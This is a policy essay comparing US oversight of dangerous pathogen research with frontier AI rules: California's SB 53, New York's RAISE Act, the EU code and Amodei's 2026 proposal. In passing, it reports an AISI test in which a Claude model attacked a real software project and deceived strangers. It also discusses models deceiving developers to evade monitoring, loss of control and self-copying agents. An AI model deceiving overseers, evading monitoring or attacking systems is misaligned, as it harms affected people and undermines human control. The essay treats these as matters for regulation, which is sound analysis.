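Some legal definitions exclude slow harms almost by accident. The U.S. Government policy defines significant negative societal consequences as "an event" with substantially negative results. Officials may add up the effects, but an event has to cause them. This excludes very little of the harm from pathogens, because an epidemic usually begins with one release or one infection, even if it lasts for years and reaches every country.

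California's SB 53 has a stricter definition, which counts only harm from a single incident and only certain kinds of harm. Suppose a popular AI system gave bad medical advice that killed one person in each of 1,000 towns. Even if a court treated the 1,000 conversations as one incident, the definition would leave out the deaths, because bad advice is not a weapon, a cyberattack, a serious crime or an escape from human control. It would also leave out gradual disempowerment, which is not a single incident or one of the kinds of harm the law covers.

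A severity trigger could also miss harm that arises from interactions between several companies' AI agents. Each developer assesses its own models, and each might truthfully report that its model would have been harmless alone.

The EU's AI Act has no such requirement. Its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on society as a whole, which could cover slow harms. But the Act's code of practice names only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It leaves companies to identify any others, so whether anyone assesses a structural effect depends largely on whether a company thinks of it.

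### Do slow harms need a trigger at all?

OpenAI deliberately leaves most slow harms out of its *Preparedness Framework*. It tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion on these grounds, and it now handles persuasion through its ordinary rules for how models behave and how people may use them.

Regulators have good reason to leave slow harms out of a severity trigger. They act on the possible severity of a pandemic because waiting to learn from the first one would be too dangerous, but slow harms provide evidence as they develop. If AI lowers wages or makes hospital software less reliable, statisticians and inspectors can see it happening, and governments can respond with taxes, labour law or safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to concentrate on making society more resilient, and are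 wary of restricting who may build powerful models.

Adding slow harms to a severity-based trigger could also stop it from singling out the few models that could help someone start a pandemic, because almost any capable model might contribute to unemployment or political manipulation. The broad definition behind the tuberculosis suspensions of 2025 had a similar fault.

But ordinary regulation works only if people notice the harm while they can still correct it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that they won't, because the voters, workers and officials who would have to act are losing influence. Antibiotic resistance is a less dramatic reason to doubt ordinary regulation. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in 1945, and it has continued to spread even though many governments have since restricted how doctors and farmers use the drugs.

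Ordinary regulation therefore seems right for slow harms that people can see and reverse, which is probably most of them. It offers much less protection against a gradual loss of people's ability to correct mistakes. A severity-based trigger wouldn't help much with that either, because removing any single model might not stop the process.

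## Who can stop the work, at what stage and at what cost?

Removing one project or model can prevent a disaster only if someone has the power to remove it. The agency funding a federal virus experiment can refuse to pay for it before anyone has made the pathogen. The decision to stop a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) belongs mostly to the company that hopes to sell it.

### What reviewers can know in advance

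A pathogen project starts as a proposal that names the virus, the planned change and the result the virologist hopes for. The national board sees the proposal before the agency funds the work. If the agency refuses, the virologist loses some months of planning, but the project has not produced a dangerous virus that someone must guard or destroy.

Proposals can be wrong about what an experiment will produce. The Congressional Research Service notes that an experiment can unintentionally make a virus more virulent or transmissible. The 2026 policy therefore also sets out when researchers should halt work already under way, but most of its controls apply earlier.

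An AI developer can describe the computation and data for a training run in advance, but the best evidence of what the model can do comes only after the developer has paid for the run.

Release comes later still, because companies usually use a new model internally first. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If those employees are right, a rule that applied only at release would keep the models from the public but would not address theft or what the models do inside the company.

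### Refusing to pay

The US government can stop a lot of pathogen research by declining to fund it, which requires no new law. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that oversight of dual-use research relies largely on this power, and that governments don't have it over language models because private companies pay for most of the work. Anthropic, for instance, made its stock market debut in November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Refusing the company a research grant would hardly affect its next model.

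Grinbaum and Adomaitis add that language models are cheap to adapt and their developers are spread across many countries, so rules in one place may not prevent misuse in another. They also note that someone could develop a model in secret, and they conclude that any governance framework for generative AI would lack "teeth".

But the pathogen rules have a similar weakness when the federal government doesn't fund the research. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Most of that work probably doesn't involve enhancing pathogens, so the figure doesn't show how much dangerous research escapes review. Still, the U.S. Government admits in the first footnote of its 2026 policy that stopping all DGOF research by American organisations would take a new law. For now, a group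 of agencies will "explore" what to do about privately funded work.

The policy "strongly" encourages but does not require institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and it warns that not doing so could count against them if they later seek federal money. A university that receives federal life-science funding must look for DGOF research that others are paying for and report it once a year, but it doesn't seem to have to stop that research. If a foundation paid for an experiment that NIH is barred from funding, the university could apparently let the work go ahead and report it.

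The select agent rules apply to everyone, regardless of who funds the work, and officials can fine those who break them. In 2023 the select agent programme had 226 organisations and 8,599 people registered. Legally enforceable oversight of pathogens in the United States is therefore mostly based on a list of named agents, while severity-based oversight depends on federal funding.

On paper, AI law is ahead in this respect. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to companies that have never received a government grant. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer for refusing. The American laws are weaker. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes those in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident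 reporting. A company has to explain what it is doing but does not have to ask permission.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis are right that governments lack the usual power to stop AI work by withholding funding, but that power would be a poor model even if they had it. Officials can use it quickly and easily, but it gives researchers a reason to look for other money. The Congressional Research Service warns that a funding ban could push pathogen work into private companies or into countries with fewer restrictions. Amodei similarly worries that pausing AI could let authoritarian states build it first. A law that applied to every developer in a country would prevent them from avoiding restrictions through private funding, but it would not stop development in other countries.

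### Keeping it in, and calling it back

An AI model, unlike a virus in a laboratory, is usually meant for other people to use, and how much control the company keeps depends on how it releases the model.

A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up all of this because it cannot monitor or change the copies people download.

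| What gets out | Who can take it back | How it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| An enhanced pathogen that escapes | Nobody, once it is widespread | It copies itself in the people it infects |
| A hosted model | The developer | The developer gives people access |
| A hosted model that someone steals | Nobody, reliably | The thieves copy the file |
| An open-weight model | Nobody | People download and copy the file |

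Developers keep control over hosted models, which is a good reason to regulate these models less strictly than enhanced pathogens. A company that releases a model too early can often correct the mistake. It can also start with a few users and learn from them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which isn't possible with a pandemic virus. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done, so someone who used it to write malicious code would still have the code.

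Releasing a model's weights openly warrants more caution beforehand because it is as irreversible as releasing a virus. Users can also alter their copies, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried that people can customise downloadable models until few guardrails remain.

Losing control of a pathogen is more dangerous than losing control of a model because a pathogen copies itself. Suppose 1,000 people download an open-weight model and one of them wants to attack a hospital. The other 999 copies make that attack no more likely to succeed. If the same 1,000 people caught a transmissible virus, nearly all of them could pass it on, whatever their intentions. Much of this difference would disappear if an AI agent could copy itself from one computer to another without help.

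The dangers from a pathogen and a model also change somewhat differently over time. People who survive an infection often have some immunity, and a vaccine may be developed later. A downloaded model keeps all its abilities as long as someone keeps the file, although it becomes less dangerous if defenders repair the flaws it can exploit.

A model is also easier to steal without anyone noticing, because the thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. This is an argument for strong security before training starts, since waiting until release would leave the finished model exposed until then. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any security incident.

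Published virology research poses a problem similar to that of open-weight models, because nobody can recall a paper once people have read it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that the restrictions on publishing the H5N1 work lasted only a few months. Under the 2026 policy, safeguards for a risky project can include telling journal publishers about it before submitting a manuscript.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (Sunstein, 2006), offers a way to think about such one-way decisions. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators know too little about its size and likelihood, Sunstein thinks they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. A financial option is a right to buy or sell something in future, and its holder pays for it even if they never use it. A developer that hosts a model for six months before publishing its weights has a similar option, because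 it can still keep the weights private if the model turns out to be dangerous in that time.

This option largely burdens other people. Grinbaum and Adomaitis warn that strict controls on dual-use AI research could obstruct the publication of models, make results harder to reproduce and exclude less established research teams that struggle to comply.

### What does a false alarm cost?

A trigger based on severity will sometimes stop work that would have done no harm. For enhanced pathogens, the loss from such a mistake depends on how useful the research is, and scientists still disagree about that.

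According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of enhancement experiments want to identify dangerous mutations before they appear in nature. They think this could help prepare vaccines and develop drugs that work against many related viruses instead of one. Critics doubt that these experiments lead to vaccines or drugs and would rather use computer models, weakened viruses or animals modified to develop the human disease. Supporters reply that safer methods can show that a virus might become capable of causing a pandemic, but that only an enhancement experiment can prove it.

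The 2017 framework required that a project have no equally effective and safer alternative, which was a clever way to limit the losses from refusing projects. If an alternative existed, refusing the riskier project meant only spending the extra time or money that the safer method would take. Refusing projects with no substitute would cause larger losses, but the panel could still approve those, as it did with the two flu projects in 2018.

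The 2026 funding ban has no such test. Apart from its footnote on medical countermeasures, it applies equally to experiments that have no substitute and those that researchers could easily replace. It therefore makes false alarms more harmful, and a broad definition can produce many of them, as the 2025 suspension of tuberculosis studies had already shown.

The 2017 test gives an odd result for general-purpose AI. For most individual tasks, a safer alternative exists, usually an older model. But refusing a new model affects everyone who would have used it, from programmers to medical researchers, and most of them have nothing to do with the danger. Nobody can list all these uses in advance. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite Sam Altman's admission that OpenAI built its business around a powerful technology without first finding a specific problem for it to solve.

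Stopping a model can also remove a protection. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that is carelessly built or maliciously used. His company sells such systems, so he has an interest in saying so, but Mythos Preview provides a real example, since it found security flaws that programmers could then repair. Supporters of enhanced-pathogen research similarly claim that it helps develop vaccines, but there is much less agreement that it has done so.

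### Sunstein's case for precaution, and against it

Sunstein is well known both for arguing for precautions against catastrophe and for warning about such precautions. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that it makes sense to guard against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss should count. Officials tend to delay when a precaution has immediate costs and distant benefits. And nobody can calculate an expected loss without probabilities, which sometimes don't exist.

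Economists call this last situation Knightian uncertainty: people can say what might happen but can't put a probability on it. Frank Knight distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) applies the idea to new technologies, including AI.

A regulator can sometimes decide without knowing the probabilities of different outcomes. If a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and bring benefits worth between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having because even the lowest estimate of its benefits exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, it would be a mistake to ban a technology that would cost society $500 million and bring at least $600 million in benefits.

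This method fails when the ranges overlap. If the harm from a technology could be anything from zero to human extinction, and the benefits anything from zero to trillions of dollars, comparing the two ranges doesn't show which is larger. A regulator might then use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B. If you knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million, A might be the better choice, but without any idea of the odds, most people would surely take B.

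The political philosopher John Rawls argued that maximin is most reasonable when the person choosing can't assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept one of the possible outcomes of the other options. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, which is a likelihood condition much like the ones in the pathogen policies.

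The main objection to the rule is that the safe option usually has its own risks and costs. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but attractive in some circumstances, such as when the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable. He sees serious problems if eliminating the worst case would impose high costs, create new risks, or give up very large benefits, which he calls potential "miracles". An earlier article, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), argues that the strongest forms of precaution forbid everything, because every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk.

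In *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, Stewart also denies that uncertainty alone justifies precaution, but would let regulators consider people's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead.

Enhanced-pathogen research may come close to meeting Rawls's conditions. If critics are right that its benefits are small, the world gives up little by refusing it and avoids a disaster that could kill millions of people. But if supporters are right, refusing it also has a terrible worst case, a natural pandemic that the research would have helped to prevent.

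General-purpose AI clearly fails the condition about gains, because people care a great deal about what it might do for medicine, science and their incomes. Anyone who thinks it could cause human extinction may reply that no gain is worth that. But they would also need to show that stopping one company or country reduces the danger rather than letting a less careful one take the lead.

This objection is much stronger against a ban than against a delay. A cure that arrives three months late still helps most of the people it would have helped, though not those who die in the meantime. A short delay can also reduce uncertainty if somebody uses it to run tests. Sunstein warns that delay has downsides too, but he is referring to regulators who put off a decision while a danger grows. If a developer waits, the model stays out of use while the evidence comes in.

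### Why AI safeguards come in steps

A virologist usually can't remove the danger from an experiment designed to study that danger. For example, finding out whether a virus can become transmissible requires an experiment that alters its transmissibility. Reviewers can ask for a weakened strain or another method, but eventually they have to approve or reject the experiment.

An AI company has more choices. It can block questions about virology while the model continues to translate letters and correct spreadsheets. If that isn't enough, it can limit access to a few vetted users, keep the model for internal work or delay its release. Because a hosted model stays on the company's computers, the company can tighten or relax these restrictions in response to new evidence, as Anthropic did when it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards.

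These steps suit a technology whose false alarms are expensive and whose abilities become clear gradually, and they make a "cannot rule out" standard practical.

These intermediate steps also have a serious weakness, because a company that can always add one more safeguard may never stop, especially with a competitor close behind. Most of the steps are unavailable once someone publishes the model's weights, so an open-weight developer faces a choice much closer to the virologist's yes or no.

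Companies have sometimes stopped anyway. Anthropic's delay is one example. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Both decisions were voluntary, and the companies were free to reverse them.

### Amodei's proposal of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline of a law that would take some of these decisions away from the companies. It would cover only frontier AI. Most of its main parts, described by Parekh and by VandeHei and Allen, have a rough counterpart in the 2026 pathogen policy.

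| Amodei's proposal | Nearest counterpart for pathogens |
|---|---|
| Developers assess a frontier model's risks when training or internal use begins | Researchers analyse risks and benefits before submitting a proposal |
| Government agencies, or outsiders they license, test the model | A national board reviews the researchers' assessment |
| The government can block a release or a training run | Agencies can refuse to fund a project |
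| Outside evaluators work inside the company, much as bank supervisors do | A university committee checks the project at least once a year |
| Developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next | The board has 90 days to review a project before it starts |

The power to block training would come closest to the control the government has over federally funded virologists. Parekh calls it close to a licence to train. It would need an act of Congress because, unlike control through federal funding, it would apply to privately funded work. Before a training run starts, an agency would also have to rely on forecasts and on what the previous model could do.

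Amodei wants to base such decisions on capability thresholds. In September he had also suggested limiting the computation that companies use for research on improving their models, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward a developer for making a model safer. An agency would stop a model that had become too capable for its safeguards and let it continue once the safeguards were good enough. That is a decent reason, but thresholds would make the law depend on the same tests that have not reliably shown whether a model has crossed one.

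The waiting period comes after training, when there is a finished model to test. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Companies could presumably keep selling a model during the wait, so most customers would lose very little if the wait proved unnecessary.

Anthropic has started with an experimental wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. The gap is easier to understand given that a company that waits alone can fall behind its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A legal wait would put each of them at less of a disadvantage because it would also hold back their American competitors, though it would not hold back developers in China unless China agreed to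 something similar.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that AI has great benefits and can be built safely.

### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies shape an industry's rules to suit themselves. He argues that a large company with one family of models can easily afford audits and evaluators, but that the same fixed costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

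Charging for an audit of each model can burden a start-up more than a large company. If each audit cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue and one model would pay 0.05% of its revenue, while a start-up with ten custom models would owe $50 million.

But it's not clear that the start-up would have any duties, because the outline is about frontier models. Parekh describes the California and New York laws as the templates that Amodei wants to strengthen, and most of the duties in California's law apply only to developers with large revenues. A federal law with a similar limit would spare nearly every small company, but it would also leave out small downloadable models, which are among the hardest to control after release. Congress could cover those models too, but then Sacks would be largely right about the cost.

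Some of the proposal also goes against Anthropic's interests. A wait before using new models in research would hurt the companies with the best models most, and Amodei does not want compliance with the law to protect AI companies from lawsuits. Regulatory capture seems more likely to come through details such as who writes the thresholds and who is licensed to test models, since the leading companies employ many of the people who understand the subject.

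Some supporters of regulation share Sacks's worry. In September, after Amodei's first essay on slowing AI down, the left-leaning *New Republic* published Noah's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026). Noah called Trump a fool for thinking that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), in the conservative *National Review*, described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as "chilly".

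The leaders of other AI companies were more supportive, at least of the general aim. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each increase. But Parekh points out that they did not specify a role for government, a waiting period or a means of enforcement.

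In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe AI models and give AI companies a legal duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would also override state AI laws, whereas Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further in most areas.

The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but as of early December VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Democratic leaders have joined the calls for a bill, but it would then go to Trump, who has dismissed them.

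## Which lessons from pathogen oversight still apply to AI?

Viruses and AI models are too different for pathogen rules to work if copied into an AI law, but a precedent can be useful even when it can't be copied. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look for lessons for AI in the history of nuclear technology. Critics of that comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is software with uses across the economy. Hatz agrees that the differences are large, but found that much of the literature doesn't rely on the two being alike.

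Some lessons are warnings. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. According to one of the reviewed works, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and rivals would probably reject a similar plan for AI. In other cases, the aim still applies but the method has to change. Nuclear inspectors track uranium, but nobody can track software in the same way, so several researchers suggest controlling the advanced chips used to train it.

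The review may make the analogy look more useful than it is, because Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history to offer insights about AI, and people who think the comparison is worthless have little reason to write such works. Still, a difference between two fields weakens a lesson only if the lesson depends on the feature that differs. Refusing a grant, for example, does little to control a rich company that doesn't need it. Having someone else check risky work is useful whether the work involves viruses or software.

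The 2026 pathogen policy offers six lessons that still apply to AI, and the closest AI provisions are in three texts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is already in force, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is optional, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show compliance with the AI Act in some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

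### Define the danger by its consequences

The select agent rules didn't cover the hybrid coronavirus made in Boston because it wasn't on their list. The 2026 policy is instead based on what an experiment could produce and how much damage that could do.

The EU code names four risks and requires developers to look for others, using information about similar models, past incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but didn't). Developers write scenarios for each risk they identify. Their tests must include open-ended ones meant to reveal unexpected abilities and behaviour.

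California's definition of catastrophic risk is based on deaths and damage, but it excludes a lot. A $1 trillion fall in share values caused by a model would not count towards the law's $1 billion threshold, because the law excludes losses in the value of equity. It also excludes the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form, unless the source is another general-purpose model. The exception for other models is clever, because it stops a developer from excusing dangerous advice by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too.

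This lesson applies less well to AI, because general-purpose models have so many uses that a test based only on consequences would cover nearly every capable model. An AI rule also needs a way to limit which models it covers, such as a compute threshold or a capability test. But a consequence test is still useful as a backstop. A policy that covered any sufficiently severe harm would have given Anthropic less discretion over whether to withhold Mythos Preview.

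### State how plausible the outcome must be

GAO criticized HHS for having no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The 2026 policy at least defines "has the potential", but not "substantial risk".

California and New York have repeated a mistake from pathogen oversight. Their AI laws apply to a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe but don't define the phrase. One company could treat a one-in-a-thousand chance as material, while another could ignore anything below one in ten. The mistake matters less for AI because the phrase mainly determines what a company must assess and report, whereas the pathogen definition determines whether the government may fund the work.

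The European Union's code requires more of developers, who must estimate both the probability and the severity of each risk. They must also sort models into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model in question has not reached, and leave a safety margin in case their tests didn't reveal everything the model could do. But the estimates don't have to be numbers. One of the code's examples is a chart that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and two companies could mean very different things by "unlikely".

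The code also requires developers to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Regulators can later compare it with what happened and learn which companies tend to be surprised. When developers set safety margins, the code tells them to consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

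This lesson still holds for AI, but the wording must also cover the possibility that tests of a finished model missed something. The code's preamble covers this by invoking the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment. The companies do something similar when they add safeguards because they can't rule out a danger.

### Have someone else decide

The 2026 pathogen policy moved reviews from the funding departments to a national board, although the funding agency still makes the final decision.

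American AI law requires much less. A large developer in California must publish its approach to using outside assessors. Each time it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how much they were involved, but it could apparently comply by reporting that they weren't involved at all. New York's law has the same wording. Earlier drafts of that law required outside audits, but the final version doesn't, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

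The EU code calls for developers to include any reports by outside evaluators in their safety report for each model, or to explain why they qualified for an exception. After release, developers must normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

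But outsiders only inform the decision. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, may not see the safety report until the day the model is released. If the company acts in good faith and provides an interim version, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days after the release. By contrast, the national board for pathogens has up to 90 days to review the work before it starts.

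Each report must include at least five random examples from every relevant test, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. But if a model misbehaved in 1% of runs, five examples would have only about a 5% chance of including a case, while 300 would have about a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more than five, and probably should if a low rate of misbehaviour would matter.

Independent review is more important for AI than for pathogen research because an AI company that holds back a model may lose billions of dollars, while a funding agency loses little by refusing a grant. It is also harder to arrange, because AI companies employ many of the people who understand their models, and a board that began work only when a model was finished would struggle to keep up. Evaluators who work inside the company during training, as Amodei has proposed, would avoid some of that delay.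 Some of the works that Hatz reviewed propose that private auditors check a company's management and security, and that a public body run the tests that matter most for safety.

### Stop and report when something unexpected happens

The pathogen policy requires people to act before anyone is hurt. The duty to stop at once and report possible DGOF research within 24 hours applies even if the virus is still safely contained. If the research "or context" of a project the board has already reviewed changes so that the risk rises, the virologist must halt the work and find out whether it needs new safeguards or another review. This can happen even when the experiment is unchanged, for example if a discovery in another laboratory shows that the virus is more dangerous than anyone thought.

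American AI laws mostly cover incidents only after they cause harm. California and New York treat the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

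| Rule | What someone must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US pathogen policy of 2026 | Work that may be DGOF research | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
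| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's ordinary reporting deadline is a fifth of California's. New York also counts the time from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. The EU code similarly covers cases where a developer only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved.

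Neither state law requires the developer to stop anything. Under the EU code, the developer decides whether a risk is still acceptable. If it decides the risk is not, it has to fix the problem before going ahead, and may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

AISI's July test shows how much these rules can miss. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, but California's law probably would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the model was deceiving strangers, not its developer. The EU code might not have required one either, since the attack failed, but it treats near misses as a possible reason to update a model's safety report or reconsider the company's whole framework.

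A reasonable objection to copying the pathogen rule is that AI models often behave unexpectedly, far more often than virology experiments do. If every surprise required a halt and a report within a day, companies would spend much of their time halted, and regulators would receive far too many reports to read. One work in the nuclear review suggests that developers decide in advance which events to report. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central registry, with agreed categories, of incidents and near misses in biological work that uses AI. It also proposes "stop conditions" for self-driving laboratories, where machines run experiments with little human involvement, so that experiments halt for review when something goes wrong.

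Stopping can also be harder for AI. A laboratory can pause an experiment and freeze the virus, but thousands of businesses may depend on a model already on sale. This difference matters little during testing, where AISI stopped every run within an hour. The lesson therefore applies best before release and to a company's own use of its models, and it no longer applies once a developer has published the weights.

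A reporting rule also needs a penalty large enough to deter violations. A laboratory that fails to report DGOF research can lose five years of federal funding. California's maximum fine is $1 million, less than one day's revenue for even the smallest of the large developers. New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Both the pathogen policy and the AI laws depend heavily on self-reporting. California therefore protects safety staff who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. MultiState notes that New York's final law has no such protection. Incident reports are confidential in both states, so the public will learn little beyond the anonymised summaries that California must publish every year from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. If a year has only one or two incidents, its summary may have to leave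 out most of what people would want to know.

### Cover private work

Oversight should extend beyond federally funded institutions. The pathogen policy is mainly a negative example of this lesson, because it doesn't bind institutions without federal funding. The AI laws do apply to private companies.

New York will also require large developers to register, much as laboratories must before they handle select agents. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a company must file a statement that identifies its owners and contacts. It must also renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of oversight. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the state can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. A full year of fines would total $365,000, only about 0.07% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million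 a year.

The state laws exclude risk from lawful federal government activity, which is almost the opposite of the gap in the pathogen policy. New York also exempts academic AI research at accredited colleges. This exemption probably makes little difference today, because few universities could afford to train a frontier model, but it could matter more if training became much cheaper.

Small companies are also mostly outside these laws. The California Legislature acknowledged in its law that models from smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass more legislation. Starting with large frontier developers seems reasonable, as long as lawmakers notice if other models begin to pose those risks.

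AI could help close the gap in the pathogen rules. GovAI wants laboratories to prove that they meet biosafety standards before they can use AI models with high-risk biological abilities, and it wants insurers and investors to consider those standards too. The government currently can't require these precautions at a private laboratory that never applies for a federal grant. But that laboratory might still want the best AI model, and the supplier could require the precautions as a condition of access. This would work only for models that the supplier hosts.

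Oversight of private work matters more for AI than for pathogens, because companies do most of the leading AI research. In the United States, the rules that cover this work are state laws, which Wiley notes conflict with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal approach. A federal law could extend the states' requirements to the whole country or remove them.

### Revise the rule on a schedule

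The U.S. Government policy requires a review at least every four years that considers new scientific risks and any problems in applying the rules. This is an improvement, because seven years passed between the 2017 framework and its replacement while officials argued over an undefined phrase.

Waiting four years for a review would be much too slow for AI. If a government had written an AI rule with that schedule when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the first review would not have been due until 30 November 2026.

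The AI rules have shorter schedules. California and New York require large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. The EU code requires the same, plus an updated safety report every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions. The code also requires developers to act sooner if, for instance, a serious incident casts doubt on their framework or a model gains new tools that change what it can do. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

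Governments have to review their own rules too. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this. But the required review leaves out the definition of catastrophic risk, so nobody would have a duty to point out if 50 deaths or $1 billion turned out to be the wrong threshold. New York's annual reports, which begin a year later, can recommend changes to any part of its law.

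Frequent revision also creates a risk that pathogen oversight mostly avoids, because AI companies write their own frameworks and can weaken them at each review. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic weakened its framework when it changed its higher biological threshold. California lets a developer make such a change first and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. The EU code requires the company to record what changed and why, and to give the AI Office the new version within five business days. Neither requires anyone outside the company to approve the change.

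| Lesson | Nearest AI rule | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Define the danger by its consequences | EU code: four named risks and a search for others | Partly, because AI needs another filter |
| State how plausible the outcome must be | EU code: estimates of probability, in words or numbers | Yes, but it must cover doubts about the tests |
| Have someone else decide | EU code: outside evaluators, though the company decides | Yes, and more strongly |
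| Stop and report | New York: 72 hours after most serious incidents, with no duty to stop | Yes before release, no for published weights |
| Cover private work | The EU and both states regulate companies directly | Yes, and more strongly |
| Revise the rule on a schedule | Yearly reviews, and six-monthly reports in the EU | Yes, but four years is too long |

### Is the main lesson a warning?

A more pessimistic reading is that pathogen oversight mostly shows what to avoid. Its definitions have relied on broad words about severe harm, and when the wording is vague, the outcome depends heavily on who applies it. Officials have used such words both to do very little, as with the four reviews under the 2017 framework, and to do far too much, as with the suspensions of 2025.

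This could be worse for AI. A company that applies a vague rule to its own models has a strong reason to decide that they fall below the threshold, while an official with the power to block models could find a possible catastrophe in almost any of them. Making the definition broader or narrower would reduce one of these problems only by making the other worse. Hatz considers such warnings a legitimate use of precedent, and they may be the most useful thing the pathogen rules offer.

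The usual reply is that an imperfect trigger is better than none. The 2017 panel reviewed few projects, but it made some of them safer. Without the framework, nobody outside the funding agency would have had to review any of them.

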